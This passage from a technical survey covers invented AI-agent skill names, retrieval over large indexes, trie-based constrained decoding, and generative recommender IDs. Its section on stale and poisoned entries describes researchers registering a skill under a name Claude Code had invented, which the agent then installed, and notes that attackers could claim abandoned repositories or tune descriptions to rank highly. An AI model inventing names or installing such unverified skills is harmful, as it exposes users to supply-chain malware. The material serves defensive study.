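| Nemotron-Cascade-2 30B | 22.8% → 0.6% | 66.5% → 58.4% | 20.7% → 16.0% |

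Some invented names remained because the models, especially Granite, did not always choose from the list of ten. A program that discarded any reply not on the list would have removed these names.

Retrieval helped the two weaker models name the right skill but made the two stronger ones worse at it. The stronger models may already have been finding some skills in other ways. The new instruction ruled out the right skill whenever it was not among the ten retrieved.

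### Where the right answers were lost

As with tools, the search has to find the right entry, and then the model has to choose it. Yuan and colleagues don't report recall at 10, so we can't tell from their results which step failed more often.

Each prompt with a known right answer contained the skill's published description. If the index also contained that description, the search should usually have returned the right skill, and most failures would have come from the model rather than the search. But the index lacked some descriptions, and matching a long description to a short name is much harder.

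A benchmark from April 2026 allows a clearer separation. In *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI*, Su, Long and colleagues (2026) collected 26,262 skills and 5,400 tasks, including medical calculations, logic problems and programming. For each task, a keyword search returned 50 skills. The model saw their names and descriptions and could load the full instructions for any or none of them. The published rates imply the following split, in rounded shares of all tasks.

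| Model | Right skill not among the 50 | Right skill listed, nothing loaded | Right skill listed, only wrong ones loaded | Right skill loaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 16% | 53% | 2% | 29% |
| GLM-5.1 | 16% | 47% | 2% | 34% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16% | 35% | 10% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 22% | 15% | 47% |

GPT-5.4 rarely loaded a wrong skill, but it often loaded none. That was often reasonable, since it could solve 62% of the tasks in the middle two columns and the last column without any skill. But when it could not solve a task alone and the right skill was on the list, it loaded nothing 60% of the time. When the right skill was missing from the list, Llama 3.1 8B loaded something anyway in 64% of cases, compared with 4% for GPT-5.4.

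Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, also found losses at both steps. They searched 34,198 skills from public repositories for those experts had written for 84 tasks. A single search using the task's text had a recall at 10 of 52.3%. When Claude Opus 4.6 could write its own queries, inspect the results and search again, recall at 10 was 68.3%.

They then measured how many tasks Claude completed as they made the conditions more realistic:

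| Condition | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Right skills supplied, Claude told to load them | 55.4% |
| Right skills supplied, Claude decides | 51.2% |
| The same, with unneeded skills added | 43.5% |
| Claude searches all the skills | 40.1% |
| No skills | 35.4% |

Most of the benefit was lost before Claude had to search. Claude loaded all the skills it needed in 49% of runs when given only those skills, and in 31% when the list also contained unneeded ones. Better search alone would therefore recover only part of the lost benefit.

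### Asking the model to check its own names

A simpler check is to ask the model whether each name is real. Yuan and colleagues tested this on seven models, giving each one a mix of real skill names and names it had invented. The models rejected 91% of the invented names, but also 90% of the real ones. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on real and invented names, was 51%, compared with 50% for a model that always answers "no".

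The models probably missed these errors because they knew little about skills. Yuan and colleagues argue instead that a model can't catch them because it judges a name with the same habits that produced it, but the models scored only 53% on names that other models had invented. Most models in Spracklen and colleagues' similar test did much better with Python packages, which are far better known.

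The check also worked poorly as a defence. When the researchers told the four open-weight models to remove any name they couldn't verify, the average hallucination rate per distinct name fell only from 40.8% to 33.2%, while the share of prompts with no answer rose from 73.9% to 87.4%. Adding this step after retrieval lowered the rate from 3.2% to 2.7% and again made the models answer less often.

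### Accepting only names that two models agree on

Different models tend to invent different skill names, so agreement is some evidence that a name is real. Requiring at least two systems to produce the same name removed 92.8% of the invented names and kept 44.8% of the real ones. Requiring three removed more than 98% of the invented names but kept only 21.9% of the real ones.

These figures count distinct names. Invented names that two or more systems shared came up more often than the others and made up 15.3% of all recommendations of invented names, so the two-system rule removes about 85% of those recommendations. Some systems ran the same model (GPT-5.4-mini ran on its own and in two agents, for example), so not every agreement was between independent models.

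The counts of invented names for the 12 systems add up to 18,338, but this analysis covers only 5,669 distinct names, and the difference is unexplained. Overlap between systems can't account for it, because 92.8% of the 5,669 names each came from only one system. The researchers may have used a subset or a stricter check, and the rule could perform differently on the full set.

Checking whether models agree on a name works least well for the invented names most useful to an attacker. For example, six models invented `classification-model-builder`, so it would pass even the test that requires three systems to agree.

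### Why larger indexes are harder to search

Every entry added to an index is another chance for a wrong result to outrank the right one. *The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2020) shows that these chances add up as errors do over many choices. If each wrong entry independently has a one-in-a-million chance of outscoring the right one, at least one will do so in 1% of searches of 10,000 entries and in 63% of searches of a million.

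One study tested real search models on 6,980 Bing queries, enlarging the index from about 10,000 passages to 8.8 million. Each query scores 100 points if the right passage ranks first, 50 if it ranks second and 33 if it ranks third, and the final score is the average. The best embedding model fell from 91.5 to 28.6, and keyword search fell from 79.9 to 17.6. Part of this drop is artificial, because the dataset usually marks only one passage as right even when others also answer the query.

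To rule out that problem, Reimers and Gurevych filled an index with random strings of letters. With 100 million of them, the best embedding model ranked a meaningless string above the right passage for 7% of queries, while keyword search never did. Random strings rarely contain the query's words, but an embedding model still assigns each one a vector, and some of those vectors are close to the vectors of real queries.

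How quickly search gets worse depends on what the index contains:

- In *As We May Search* (2026), the ranking score of an embedding search fell only from 0.990 to 0.910 as the index grew from 1,000 to 100,000 documents.
- *When More Documents Hurt RAG* (2026) kept 32 queries and their answers fixed and added other documents from the same collection. Recall at 10 fell from 100% with 16 documents to 75% with 1,128.
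- *FormBench* (2026) searched patents for chemical formulations, where many passages are nearly alike. As the index grew from about 23,000 unneeded passages to 749,000, all ten models got worse. A model trained on this kind of text fell from 0.746 to 0.512, while one commercial model fell from 0.341 to 0.063.

Skill registries also contain many near-duplicates. In *SkillSeek*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for skills for the same tasks in a curated set of 192 and a marketplace collection of 34,000. Recall at 5 fell from 54.6% in the curated set to 39.1% in the marketplace collection for keyword search, and to 37.9% for embedding search. Some of the agent's worst results came when the search ranked a skill with almost the same description above the right one. On one task, this error left the agent's score 80 points lower than with no skill.

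A second model can reorder the search results by reading each candidate alongside the request. In Su and colleagues' test, reordering put the right skill first for 92% of medical calculations, up from 29%. For logic problems, the share rose only from 12% to 31%, partly because the 50 candidates often didn't include the right skill.

### How much the length of a vector matters

Embedding search represents every entry with a vector of the same length, usually between a few hundred and a few thousand numbers. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that this length limits which sets of results a search can return. Suppose that, for every possible set of k entries out of n, some query must score those k above all the others by a gap of at least 2γ, on a scale from −1 to 1. The vectors then need a length d of at least

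d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k entries from n. Each set needs its own query vector, these vectors must be at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of them fit into d dimensions.

With γ = 0.1 and a million entries, the minimum embedding length is 52 dimensions for sets of ten and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. Few embedding models go beyond 4,096. A request for a single package or skill has k = 1, which gives a minimum of only 6, so the theorem matters more for requests that need a particular combination of many entries.

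Real models fall far short of what the theorem allows. Weller and colleagues wrote 50,000 short descriptions of people's tastes and 1,000 queries such as "who likes apples?", each with two right answers. Embedding models found less than 20% of the answers in their top 100 results, while keyword search was almost perfect. But in a version with 46 descriptions, replacing words with synonyms cut keyword search's score by 89%.

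Later work suggests that vector length is rarely the main problem. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) proved in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that, for sets of k entries drawn from n, the length needed for the widest possible gap grows only in proportion to k × log(n/k). When k is small, going from a million entries to a billion therefore requires vectors only about 50% longer.

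In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) kept the entries' vectors fixed and used the known answers to calculate a good vector for each query. Searching with these vectors found more than 95% of the right entries on nearly all of 20 datasets. Searching with vectors that real models produced from the query's text rarely found more than half, even after the models were trained on similar queries. Knowing the answers makes the first task much easier, so 95% is not a realistic target, but the result shows that the entries' vectors did not cause the models' low scores.

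When an agent searches for a skill, the harder part is probably rewording the user's problem to resemble the publisher's description. In *Imagine Before Acting* (2026), the agent imagines the skill it needs before searching, which raised recall at 10 from 64.9% to 71.7% on one benchmark. An invented skill can therefore be useful if the agent uses it only as a search query.

### Stale and poisoned entries

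A search index is a copy of the registry from one moment. If a publisher adds a skill after that, the search can't return it, so even a perfect model can't choose it. Churilov had a similar problem with old package lists, which made newly registered names look invented.

A registry search can also return an old entry whose source has been abandoned. Yang and colleagues cite a survey by Holzbauer and colleagues that found 121 marketplace skills pointing to abandoned repositories. The names and descriptions of these skills can still match a request, but anyone could claim the repositories and replace the contents.

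Other entries may be dangerous from the start. *Technical Report* (2026), a study of threats from agent skills, found that security detectors raised critical alerts for up to 10.9% of the skills on the registry ClawHub. They raised almost none for the 100 most popular skills on another site, Skills.sh, but popular skills are probably safer than a registry's skills overall. Because alerts can be false, *Context Matters* (2026) checks whether the code around a flagged skill shows a harmless reason for its behaviour.

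Yuan and colleagues showed how an invented name can become a registered one. After a prompt led Claude Code to invent the skill name `classification-model-builder`, they published a harmless skill under that name on GitHub and repeated the prompt. Claude Code recommended the name again and, when told to install the skill, found the researchers' repository and installed it from there. SkillsMP collects skills from public repositories, so a registry search could then return the skill as a real entry. An attacker could also write a skill's description to match common requests, which would move it up the search results.

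## How does constrained decoding force a valid name, and what does it cost?

Constrained decoding guarantees a name from the list because, before the model picks each token, it blocks every token that can't continue a listed name. Recent software does this with almost no delay, even for 100,000 names. The main drawback is that the model may choose the wrong name. Blocking tokens one step at a time can favour the wrong beginning of a name, and a model that would have invented a name often picks a real one that doesn't fit the request.

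### The algorithm

The software first stores the valid names in a trie. It then repeats four steps until the name is complete:

1. Find the point in the trie that the text written so far has reached.
2. List the tokens that lead from there towards at least one valid name.
3. Set the probability of every other token to zero.
4. Divide the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one, and pick a token.

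An allowed token t therefore gets the probability

P′(t) = P(t) ÷ (sum of P over all allowed tokens)

Xu and Bouyarmane illustrate this with three names that share a beginning: `medical_billing`, `medical_coding` and `medical_records`. Suppose these are an agent's only tools and a patient asks for a copy of her test results. The probabilities below are invented.

| Written so far | Model's probabilities | After blocking |
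|---|---|---|
| nothing | `medical` 0.30, all others 0.70 | `medical` 1.00 |
| `medical` | `_rec` 0.45, `_hist` 0.30, `_bill` 0.15, `_cod` 0.05, all others 0.05 | `_rec` 0.69, `_bill` 0.23, `_cod` 0.08 |
| `medical_rec` | `ords` 0.97, all others 0.03 | `ords` 1.00 |

The model has a choice only at the second step. After `medical_records`, the software allows only the marker that ends the output. If one name is the start of another, as with `camelot` and `camelot-py`, the software has to allow both the end marker and `-py` after `camelot`.

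Constrained decoding predates today's agents. In 2021, De Cao and colleagues' GENRE system used a trie to make a model write only the names of entities in a knowledge base. Action masking in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, similarly gives illegal moves a probability of zero.

### Why long lists were a problem

Most constrained decoding software accepts a grammar, a set of rules that can describe formats such as dates and nested data. It compiles the rules before the model starts writing, which takes longer when more values are permitted. In Xu and Bouyarmane's tests, the widely used program XGrammar took 3 milliseconds to compile rules for ten names, 239 milliseconds for 10,000 and 2.7 seconds for 100,000. These times are tolerable for a fixed list, because the software can reuse the result, but they matter more when a long list changes with every request.

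AI companies also limit the lists that developers can send them:

- According to OpenAI's *Structured outputs*, one request format can contain up to 1,000 listed values. A single list with more than 250 values can have at most 15,000 characters, so 1,000 names can average only 15 characters each. A forum thread, *500 Enums Limitation in Structured Output*, records an earlier cap of 500.
- Anthropic's *Structured outputs* gives no maximum list length, but it stops compiling after 180 seconds and has unpublished limits on the size of the compiled grammar. It also allows at most 20 tools with guaranteed formats per request.
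- Google Cloud's *Structured output* gives no number either, but warns that a list with many values can cause an error. On Google's developer forum, one user reported a limit of about 120 values for Gemini 1.5 Pro in *Max number of enums in response Schema for structured output*. Another reported a failure at about 100 for Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Error with too many enums in structured output*. Newer models may accept more.

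PyPI has far more names than OpenAI's cap allows. A developer can stay under the cap by searching the registry first and sending only the results as the permitted list.

The guarantee fails if the model refuses the request or runs out of tokens halfway through a name. Anthropic also warns that Claude may change a listed value's capitalization, for example by writing "Topic" for "topic". This is harmless for a label but can break an identifier that has to match exactly. Anthropic advises developers to ignore capitalization when comparing values and to avoid values that differ only in capitalization.

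### Making long lists fast

A token often covers several characters, so a trie built from characters doesn't directly show which tokens are allowed. In the example, `medical` is a single token that spans seven characters of the trie. Checking each of a model's 150,000 or so tokens at every point in the trie would take far too long.

Xu and Bouyarmane solved this with the Aho-Corasick algorithm, a 1975 method for finding many search terms in one pass through a text. They treat the model's tokens as the search terms and the paths through the trie as the text. When the algorithm reaches the end of a token, it records the token as allowed at the point where it began. For example, it finds `medical` after seven characters and records it at the start of the trie. The algorithm runs once per list, and the software then only looks up the allowed tokens at each step.

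GENRE's simpler approach splits each name into tokens in advance and builds the trie from those. It is faster than the character method for short lists, but the two take about the same time at 1,000 names, and the character method is seven times as fast at 10,000. They gave identical answers in 400 test cases.

The table compares the new method with two existing programs on a list of 10,000 names.

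| Software | Preparing the list | Finding the allowed tokens at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and Bouyarmane's trie | 40 milliseconds | 0.65 microseconds |
| XGrammar | 239 milliseconds | 5.9 microseconds |
| LLGuidance | 24 milliseconds | 141 microseconds |

None of these step times matters much for a single user, since the model itself takes about 10 milliseconds per token. But they add up on a server that handles many requests at once. With 128 requests, LLGuidance took 3.7 milliseconds per step to find the allowed tokens, while the trie took 0.01 milliseconds.

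In the largest speed test, with 256 simultaneous requests and 1,000 names, the trie completed 219 requests per second and XGrammar completed 7.5. Much of that gap comes from how XGrammar connects to vLLM, the server software in the test, so the gap may be smaller on other servers. The trie was also about twice as fast as using no constraint, because a constrained answer ends as soon as the name is complete. Constrained answers averaged 3.2 tokens, compared with 8.7 for unconstrained ones.

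### Validity and accuracy

With the trie, every answer was on the list. Without it, the small model Qwen3-8B gave a valid tool name 97% of the time with 500 options, 84% with 1,000, 89% with 2,000 and 98% with 5,000. Each figure comes from 100 samples, and validity did not decline steadily as the list grew. The results for 2,000 and 5,000 options are also hard to interpret, because the naming method Xu and Bouyarmane describe allows only 1,100 different names. It combines an action and a resource, with or without a service, drawing on ten of each.

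They measured accuracy on four public tests in which a model assigns a question or request to one of 42 to 150 labels, which the prompt always listed. Constrained decoding was most accurate in 21 of 24 combinations of model and test. That count uses the better of two constrained methods, answering at once and reasoning first, so a developer who picks one in advance should expect it to come first less often.

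In a direct comparison, the model answers the same prompt immediately, with and without the constraint. Among the five models with detailed results, the constraint raised accuracy in 14 of 20 cases, made no difference in two and lowered it in four. Three of the four decreases were on CLINC150, the test with the most labels.

Gemma3 12B's accuracy on CLINC150 fell from 87.6% to 83.0% under constrained decoding. Invalid answers can't explain the loss, because the model gave a valid label 99.6% of the time without the constraint. The tests used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token, so the constraint should not change an answer that exactly matches a label. One possible reason for the drop is that the researchers matched unconstrained answers loosely to the list, so "Calendar" may have counted as `calendar`. Another is that some labels begin with other labels,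 as `calendar_update` begins with `calendar`. If a model normally ends its answer with a line break and the constraint blocks line breaks, it may continue into the longer label.

### How blocking can skew the choice

Step-by-step blocking checks only whether a token can lead to some valid name, not how likely the model would be to complete a valid name from there without blocking. For example, a model might be choosing between two first tokens, A and B.

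| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probability for the first token | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Share of what follows that is valid | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Probability of starting here and writing a valid name | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Chosen by step-by-step blocking | 60% | 40% |
| Chosen if the model wrote freely and only valid names counted | 14% | 86% |

The last row divides 0.06 and 0.36 by their sum, 0.42. Step-by-step blocking allows both tokens because each can begin a valid name, so it leaves their probabilities unchanged. After choosing A, the model has to continue with one of the few valid names that begin with A, even though it assigned most of them a low probability. With greedy decoding, it would choose A every time.

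Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Auto-Regressive Decoding Constrains Generative Retrieval*, proved that this error can remain even in an ideal model. Their model has the exact relevance of every possible identifier to a request, but no information about which identifiers a particular catalogue contains. Each identifier has the same chance p of being in the catalogue. They measured the error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the correct probabilities for the first token and those that blocking produces. The divergence is zero when the two agree, and about 0.45 in the example with A and B.

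When the number of possible first tokens is large, the error is at least roughly

0.05 × A / p

Here A measures concentration and is not the token in the example. It is close to 1 when nearly all the relevance behind each first token belongs to a single identifier, and much lower when many identifiers share it. Concentration increases the error because the one identifier that matters may be missing from the catalogue, and the model still gives the first token its full probability even though nothing suitable follows. In simulations, the error ranged from about 0.19 with evenly spread relevance to about 6 with highly concentrated relevance.

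If relevance is spread perfectly evenly, the limit becomes 0.05 × k / n, for k possible first tokens and n entries in the catalogue. A larger catalogue then reduces the error, because valid entries are spread more evenly among the first tokens. Real registries are not random samples of all possible names, so these formulas can't predict the error for PyPI or npm.

The result also assumes that the model doesn't know what the catalogue contains. Wu and colleagues note that the error would not arise if the model had been trained on the same catalogue, as models that recommend products often are. Listing the valid names in the prompt should also reduce the error, since the model can then avoid beginnings that don't lead to a suitable name. The accuracy tests above included such a list, so they may understate the error for a registry too long to list.

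### Why beam search can miss good options

Beam search keeps several beginnings of a name instead of one, extends each, and keeps the most probable results. Wu and colleagues showed that it can find one good answer while missing many others. This happens because a beginning's probability is the total probability of all the options that start with it, so a beginning shared by millions of poor options can rank above one that leads to a good option.

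In the simulation, each first token led to about 34 million entries. An ordinary entry scored at most 2.7, and a relevant one scored about 5,400. The scores of the ordinary entries behind each first token added up to roughly 39 million, with chance variation of about 3,800 between tokens. A relevant entry therefore often failed to raise its first token's total above the others. The top-ranked first token always led to a relevant entry, but when the search kept only as many first tokens as led to relevant entries, it found about half of the right ones.

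The pattern was similar in a collection of 8.8 million web passages whose identifiers began with one of 256 codes. Depending on the set of queries, the search found 54% to 68% of the relevant first codes, and its top choice was relevant 70% to 91% of the time. The relevance scores came from another model, and the researchers extrapolated all but the top 10,000 for each query. The top choice matters most for an agent that needs one package, so missing many of the good options is a bigger problem for a search engine or a shop.

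### Correcting the skew

An exact correction has to look ahead to complete names. If the list is short, the software can calculate the probability of each name and choose using those probabilities. Doing this for all of PyPI would take far too much computation per request, though the software could reuse some of the work for names that begin the same way.

The software can also let the model write freely and try again whenever the name is invalid. This gives the correct 14% for A in the example and takes 2.4 attempts on average, since 42% of attempts succeed. If only 1% of a model's answers are valid, this method takes about 100 attempts on average.

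Grammar-aligned decoding, a method from 2024, learns from repeated attempts at the same request. It records how much probability led to invalid text and gives less weight to the beginnings that led there. The first attempt is no better than ordinary blocking, and the probabilities approach the correct ones only as attempts accumulate, which makes the method slow for an agent that needs a single answer quickly.

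Changing the identifiers or the training has drawbacks too. Wu and colleagues discuss giving related entries the same beginning, which makes good branches easier to find but leaves many possible codes unused. A developer can also train the model to score each beginning by its best entry instead of the total of all its entries. This would solve the problem with beam search, but the developer would have to discard much of the training data and have high-quality examples for the rest.

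### Real names that don't fit

Even with a perfect correction, the constraint forces the model to choose a real but wrong name if the right one is missing from the list or the model doesn't recognise it. In the tool example, the model gave `_hist` a probability of 0.30, perhaps as part of the name `medical_history`, which isn't on the list. Blocking `_hist` moved that probability to three tools that do other things.

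On Banking77, a test of customers' banking questions that each have a right label, Qwen3-1.7B gave a valid label only 6.6% of the time and the right one 4.8% of the time. With constrained decoding, every label was valid and 24.8% were right, but valid but wrong labels rose from about 2% of answers to 75%.

Without the constraint, Qwen3-1.7B and Mistral 7B gave invalid answers more than a fifth of the time in five of their eight tests. In those five, the constraint added only 4 to 27 right answers for every 100 invalid ones. Most of the invalid answers also became valid but wrong names, which a lookup can't catch.

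With very long lists, every answer can be valid and almost none correct. When Xu and Bouyarmane used all 74,719 diagnosis codes as the list, every answer was a real code and none was right. With a list of 1,500 invented product names, 4% of answers were right. The unconstrained model scored zero on both lists, so the constraint did not cause the errors. But it made them harder to notice, because an invalid code would have alerted someone.

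A separate check for relevance can remove some bad choices. *GRAFT* (da Silva, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds related scientific papers by writing identifiers under a trie constraint, and discards any paper that a separate map of related papers doesn't connect to the query. This raised recall at 20 by 13% compared with combining the results without the map. The gain is partly built in, because the researchers used the same map to decide which answers were right.

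### A "none of these" option

A developer can add `none_of_these` to the list so that the model has a valid way to decline. OpenAI warns that a model may hallucinate when the input is unrelated to the required format, and suggests telling it to return an empty value or a fixed sentence. Google Cloud recommends letting fields be empty for the same reason. Neither company gives measurements.

Xu and Bouyarmane didn't test such an option either. They could have done so with the requests published in CLINC150 that fit none of its labels, but they used only requests that had a correct label.

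Results from agents that could decline suggest that the benefit of this option depends heavily on the model. In Su and colleagues' skill test, Llama 3.1 8B seldom declined when the right skill was missing. GPT-5.4 nearly always declined in that case, but it also declined too often when the right skill was listed.

If `none_of_these` is in the trie with the three medical tools, the model can choose it only at the first token. A model that would otherwise write `medical_history` will probably start with `medical`. The decoder then blocks `_hist`, and the model can no longer decline. To decline, the model has to rule out every listed tool before it starts writing the name, which is a reason to put the list in the prompt and let the model reason first.

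### Reasoning before the answer

The constraint can apply to only part of what a model writes. Anthropic, for example, leaves Claude's thinking unconstrained and restricts only the answer. Xu and Bouyarmane tested a similar approach in two stages. The model first reasoned freely for up to 300 tokens, then received that reasoning in a new prompt and chose a label. The table gives each model's average accuracy across the four label tests.

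| Model | At once, free | At once, constrained | Reasoning first, free | Reasoning first, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 22.6% | 33.8% | 38.5% | 43.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.0% | 59.0% | 52.9% | 68.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.4% | 56.5% | 36.6% | 51.5% |
| Gemma3 12B | 75.0% | 73.8% | 63.6% | 71.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 75.6% | 77.6% | 68.4% | 72.9% |

With the constraint in place, reasoning first raised the two Qwen models' scores by about ten points on average but lowered the other three models' scores. The 300-token limit may have cut some reasoning short, and a wrong conclusion in the first stage can lead to a wrong answer in the second. The results don't support reasoning first as a general rule, at least for models of this size.

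When the models reasoned first, the constraint raised average accuracy by 4 to 16 points for all five, because without it they often failed to give a valid label. On TREC, a test of sorting questions by type, only 37% of Gemma3 12B's unconstrained answers after reasoning were valid, and the constraint raised its accuracy from 23% to 58%.

None of these tests included the large commercial models that run most agents, or a registry too long to fit in the prompt. With such a registry, software can still constrain just the names the model writes, as the defence PackMonitor does for packages, but the model has to reason about the options without seeing them.

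## How do product catalogues with millions of items keep recommendations real?

Shops and video sites can guarantee that every recommendation is a real item by blocking, at each step, any code that leads to nothing in the catalogue. Recent software does this fast enough for lists of hundreds of millions of entries. Choosing items the user will want is harder, and so is following stock levels, delivery areas and other conditions that differ from one request to the next.

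A conventional recommender scores the items in the catalogue for each user, often by comparing vectors, and shows the highest-scoring ones. A generative recommender writes the identifier of the next item one token at a time, much as a language model writes a package name. The identifier is usually a semantic ID, a short sequence of learned codes in which similar items share their first codes.

### How a semantic ID is built

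Rajput, Mehta and colleagues (2023), in *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval*, introduced this approach in a system called TIGER. They built each product's ID in four steps:

1. A text-encoding model turned the product's title, price, brand and category into a vector of 768 numbers, and a second network compressed it to 32.
2. The software compared this vector with 256 reference vectors and recorded the number of the closest one as the first code.
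3. It subtracted that reference vector and compared the remainder with a second set of 256, which gave the second code. Repeating this with a third set gave the third code.
4. It added a fourth code to tell apart any products with the same first three.

In a simplified example, each product is a single number instead of a vector. The first set of references is 0, 30, 60 and 90, and the second is −10, −5, 0, 5 and 10. A product at 67 is closest to 60, which leaves 7, and 7 is closest to 5. A product at 69 is also closest to 60, but the remaining 9 is closest to 10. The two products therefore share their first code but not their second. A product at 31 gets a different first code because it is closest to 30.

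TIGER takes the codes of the products a user has already reviewed and predicts the codes of the next one. Similar products have codes that begin the same way, which lets TIGER apply what it learns about one shampoo to another. On Amazon's beauty products, the right product was among the top ten recommendations for 6.5% of users, compared with 4.3% when the codes were random. On Amazon's sports products, the figures were 4.0% and 1.2%.

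Codes also save memory, because the model stores vectors for 1,024 codes instead of one for every product. *Efficient Item ID Generation for Large-Scale LLM-based Recommendation* (Subbiah, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) instead gave every item its own token. The model then picks an item in one step, which made it 5 to 14 times more efficient to run. But the item vectors take about 0.5 billion parameters per million items, so a catalogue of 100 million would need about 50 billion.

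### How few of the possible IDs are real

Three codes, each from a set of 8,192, allow about 550 billion combinations. A catalogue of 100 million items would use about 0.02% of them.

Real catalogues are much sparser, mainly because their IDs are longer. *Vectorizing the Trie* (Su, Katsman and colleagues, 2026) describes YouTube's system, and *LEGIT* (Fang, Liu and Saliba, 2026) describes a search engine that Uber is building for its food delivery service, Uber Eats. *ZeroGR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a project with the Chinese video company Kuaishou, gives typical figures for systems in commercial use.

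| System | Codes per ID | Possible IDs | Real items or IDs | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 3 | 550 billion | 100 million | 1 in 5,500 |
| TIGER, Amazon beauty products | 4 | 4.3 billion | 12,101 | 1 in 355,000 |
| Typical figures from Yang and colleagues | not given | over 10¹⁶ | 10 to 100 million | under 1 in 100 million |
| Uber Eats, menu items | 5 | 6 × 10¹⁷ | about 10 million | 1 in 60 billion |
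| YouTube | 8 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 100 million to 1 billion | under 1 in 10¹⁷ |

Rajput and colleagues put the number of possible TIGER IDs at about 4 trillion, but four codes with 256 possible values each allow only 4.3 billion (256⁴). Even the lower figure overstates the difficulty, because the fourth code only separates products that share the first three. Those first three codes allow 16.8 million combinations, and the beauty products use at most 0.07% of them.

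In such sparse sets, a lookup would catch almost any random mistake, but the site would still need a replacement to show. Rajput and colleagues suggest generating more IDs than needed and discarding the invalid ones.

### How often recommenders leave the catalogue

A trained recommender writes far fewer nonexistent IDs than one might expect when most possible IDs match no product. Rajput and colleagues trained TIGER separately on three Amazon categories of about 12,000 to 18,000 products each and did not restrict its output to real IDs. Depending on the category, 0.1% to 1.6% of the IDs in its top ten were invalid, as were 0.3% to 6% of those in its top 20. Unlike a coding model recalling package names, TIGER was tested on the same small catalogue it had learned from.

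Some recommenders write ordinary titles instead of codes. Goksu, Yilmaz and Gunduz Oguducu (2026), in *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to recommend films from a list of 3,883. For each of 4,995 users, they gave the model ten films the user had liked and asked for ten more. Without a constraint, 2.08% of the recommended titles were not on the list, and constraining the output with a trie reduced this to zero.

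In Uber's test, by contrast, none of the stores the model wrote existed when it ran without the trie and the rules that depend on it, although the pages looked complete. Fang and colleagues built their model from Qwen3, a general language model, and did not measure the quality of its recommendations. The model may have had little training on which codes belong together. Yang and colleagues report that a well-trained model rarely writes invalid codes, so Uber's figure is probably not typical.

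### Making the constraint fast enough

Recommenders have to answer quickly, and checking every code takes time. *Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2025) still found that unconstrained search took significantly less computation. An ordinary trie is slow because the software follows links to data scattered around memory, while the chips that run models work best when they read neighbouring data and do the same operation for many sequences at once. If the trie is on a separate processor, the model also has to wait for it at every step.

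YouTube's method, STATIC, flattens the trie into three lists. The first shows where each point's entries begin and end in the other two, the second gives the allowed codes, and the third gives the point that each code leads to. In one example, the first list assigns places 5 and 6 to point 4. At those places, the second list has codes 2 and 3, and the third has points 6 and 7. From point 4, the model can therefore write code 2 and move to point 6, or write code 3 and move to point 7.

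STATIC looks up the first two codes in a table of all 4.2 million pairs. At each later step, it reads the same number of entries for every sequence and ignores any it doesn't need, so the chip can process all the sequences together.

Su and colleagues tested the method at YouTube with a model of 3 billion parameters, a beam search that kept 70 partial sequences, and a list of 20 million videos uploaded in the previous seven days. They wanted each step to take no more than 10 milliseconds.

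| Method | Added time per step | Added share of inference time |
|---|---|---|
| Binary search, checking every code | 34.1 ms | 260% |
| Trie on a separate processor | 31.3 ms | 239% |
| Compressed table with 2.1% false positives | 12.3 ms | 94% |
| Binary search, checking only the 50 likeliest codes | 1.56 ms | 11.9% |
| STATIC | 0.033 ms | 0.25% |

STATIC needs at most about 90 megabytes of memory per million videos, or less than 2 gigabytes for this list.

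In a live test, YouTube added the constrained model as an extra source of suggestions for its home feed of short videos. Every suggestion from the model met the seven-day limit. Views of videos less than a week old rose by 5.1%, and the click-through rate rose by 0.15%. The test doesn't show how much of this came from the constraint, because any additional source of recent videos might have increased their views.

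Faster checks can also improve results by letting beam search keep more beginnings. In *FlashTrie*, Anandakumar, Mukkara and colleagues (2026) built a trie of 800 million keywords that Microsoft uses to match searches with advertisements. It takes up about 3 gigabytes on a graphics processor (GPU). When the search kept 1,000 beginnings, checking them took an average of 1.9 milliseconds on the GPU and 46 on a CPU. Keeping 1,000 beginnings instead of 100 raised the share of the top 100 results that another model classified as relevant from 53% to 78%. In a live test, FlashTrie raised advertising revenue by 0.71%.

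ZeroGR saves time by finding the valid codes before the model scores them. In Kuaishou's data, at most 14.3% of the codes were valid at the second step and only 0.05% at the fifth, so a model that scored every code would mostly have scored invalid ones. Finding the valid codes first made filtering, scoring and selection up to 9.9 times faster than with existing methods.

Filtering first can change which items the search returns, because rescaling the probabilities at each step favours some beginnings over others. On a public film dataset, the two orders returned 99.9% of the same items, but the dataset has fewer than 4,000 films, so the difference could be larger elsewhere. *Efficient Wide-Beam Generative Retrieval with Model-Native Trie Decoding and Shared-Context Attention* (Jhaveri, Mor and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at LinkedIn that avoids the problem by keeping the original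 probabilities. The system still handled up to 5.57 times as many requests, partly because it also processes the prompt more efficiently.

### New items and sold-out items

A new product can get a semantic ID from its description before anyone buys it. The model can in principle recommend the product because the ID's first codes match those of products in the training data, but models strongly favour the products they were trained on.

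Su and colleagues removed the newest 2% of products from the training data in three Amazon categories and tested the model on users whose next product was one of them. Without a constraint, the model's first recommendation was never right. When they restricted it to the new products, its first recommendation was right 1.2% to 4.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% to 0.4% for random guesses from the same list. A shop usually doesn't know whether a customer's next purchase will be a new product, so this method suits a separate "new arrivals" section better than general recommendations.

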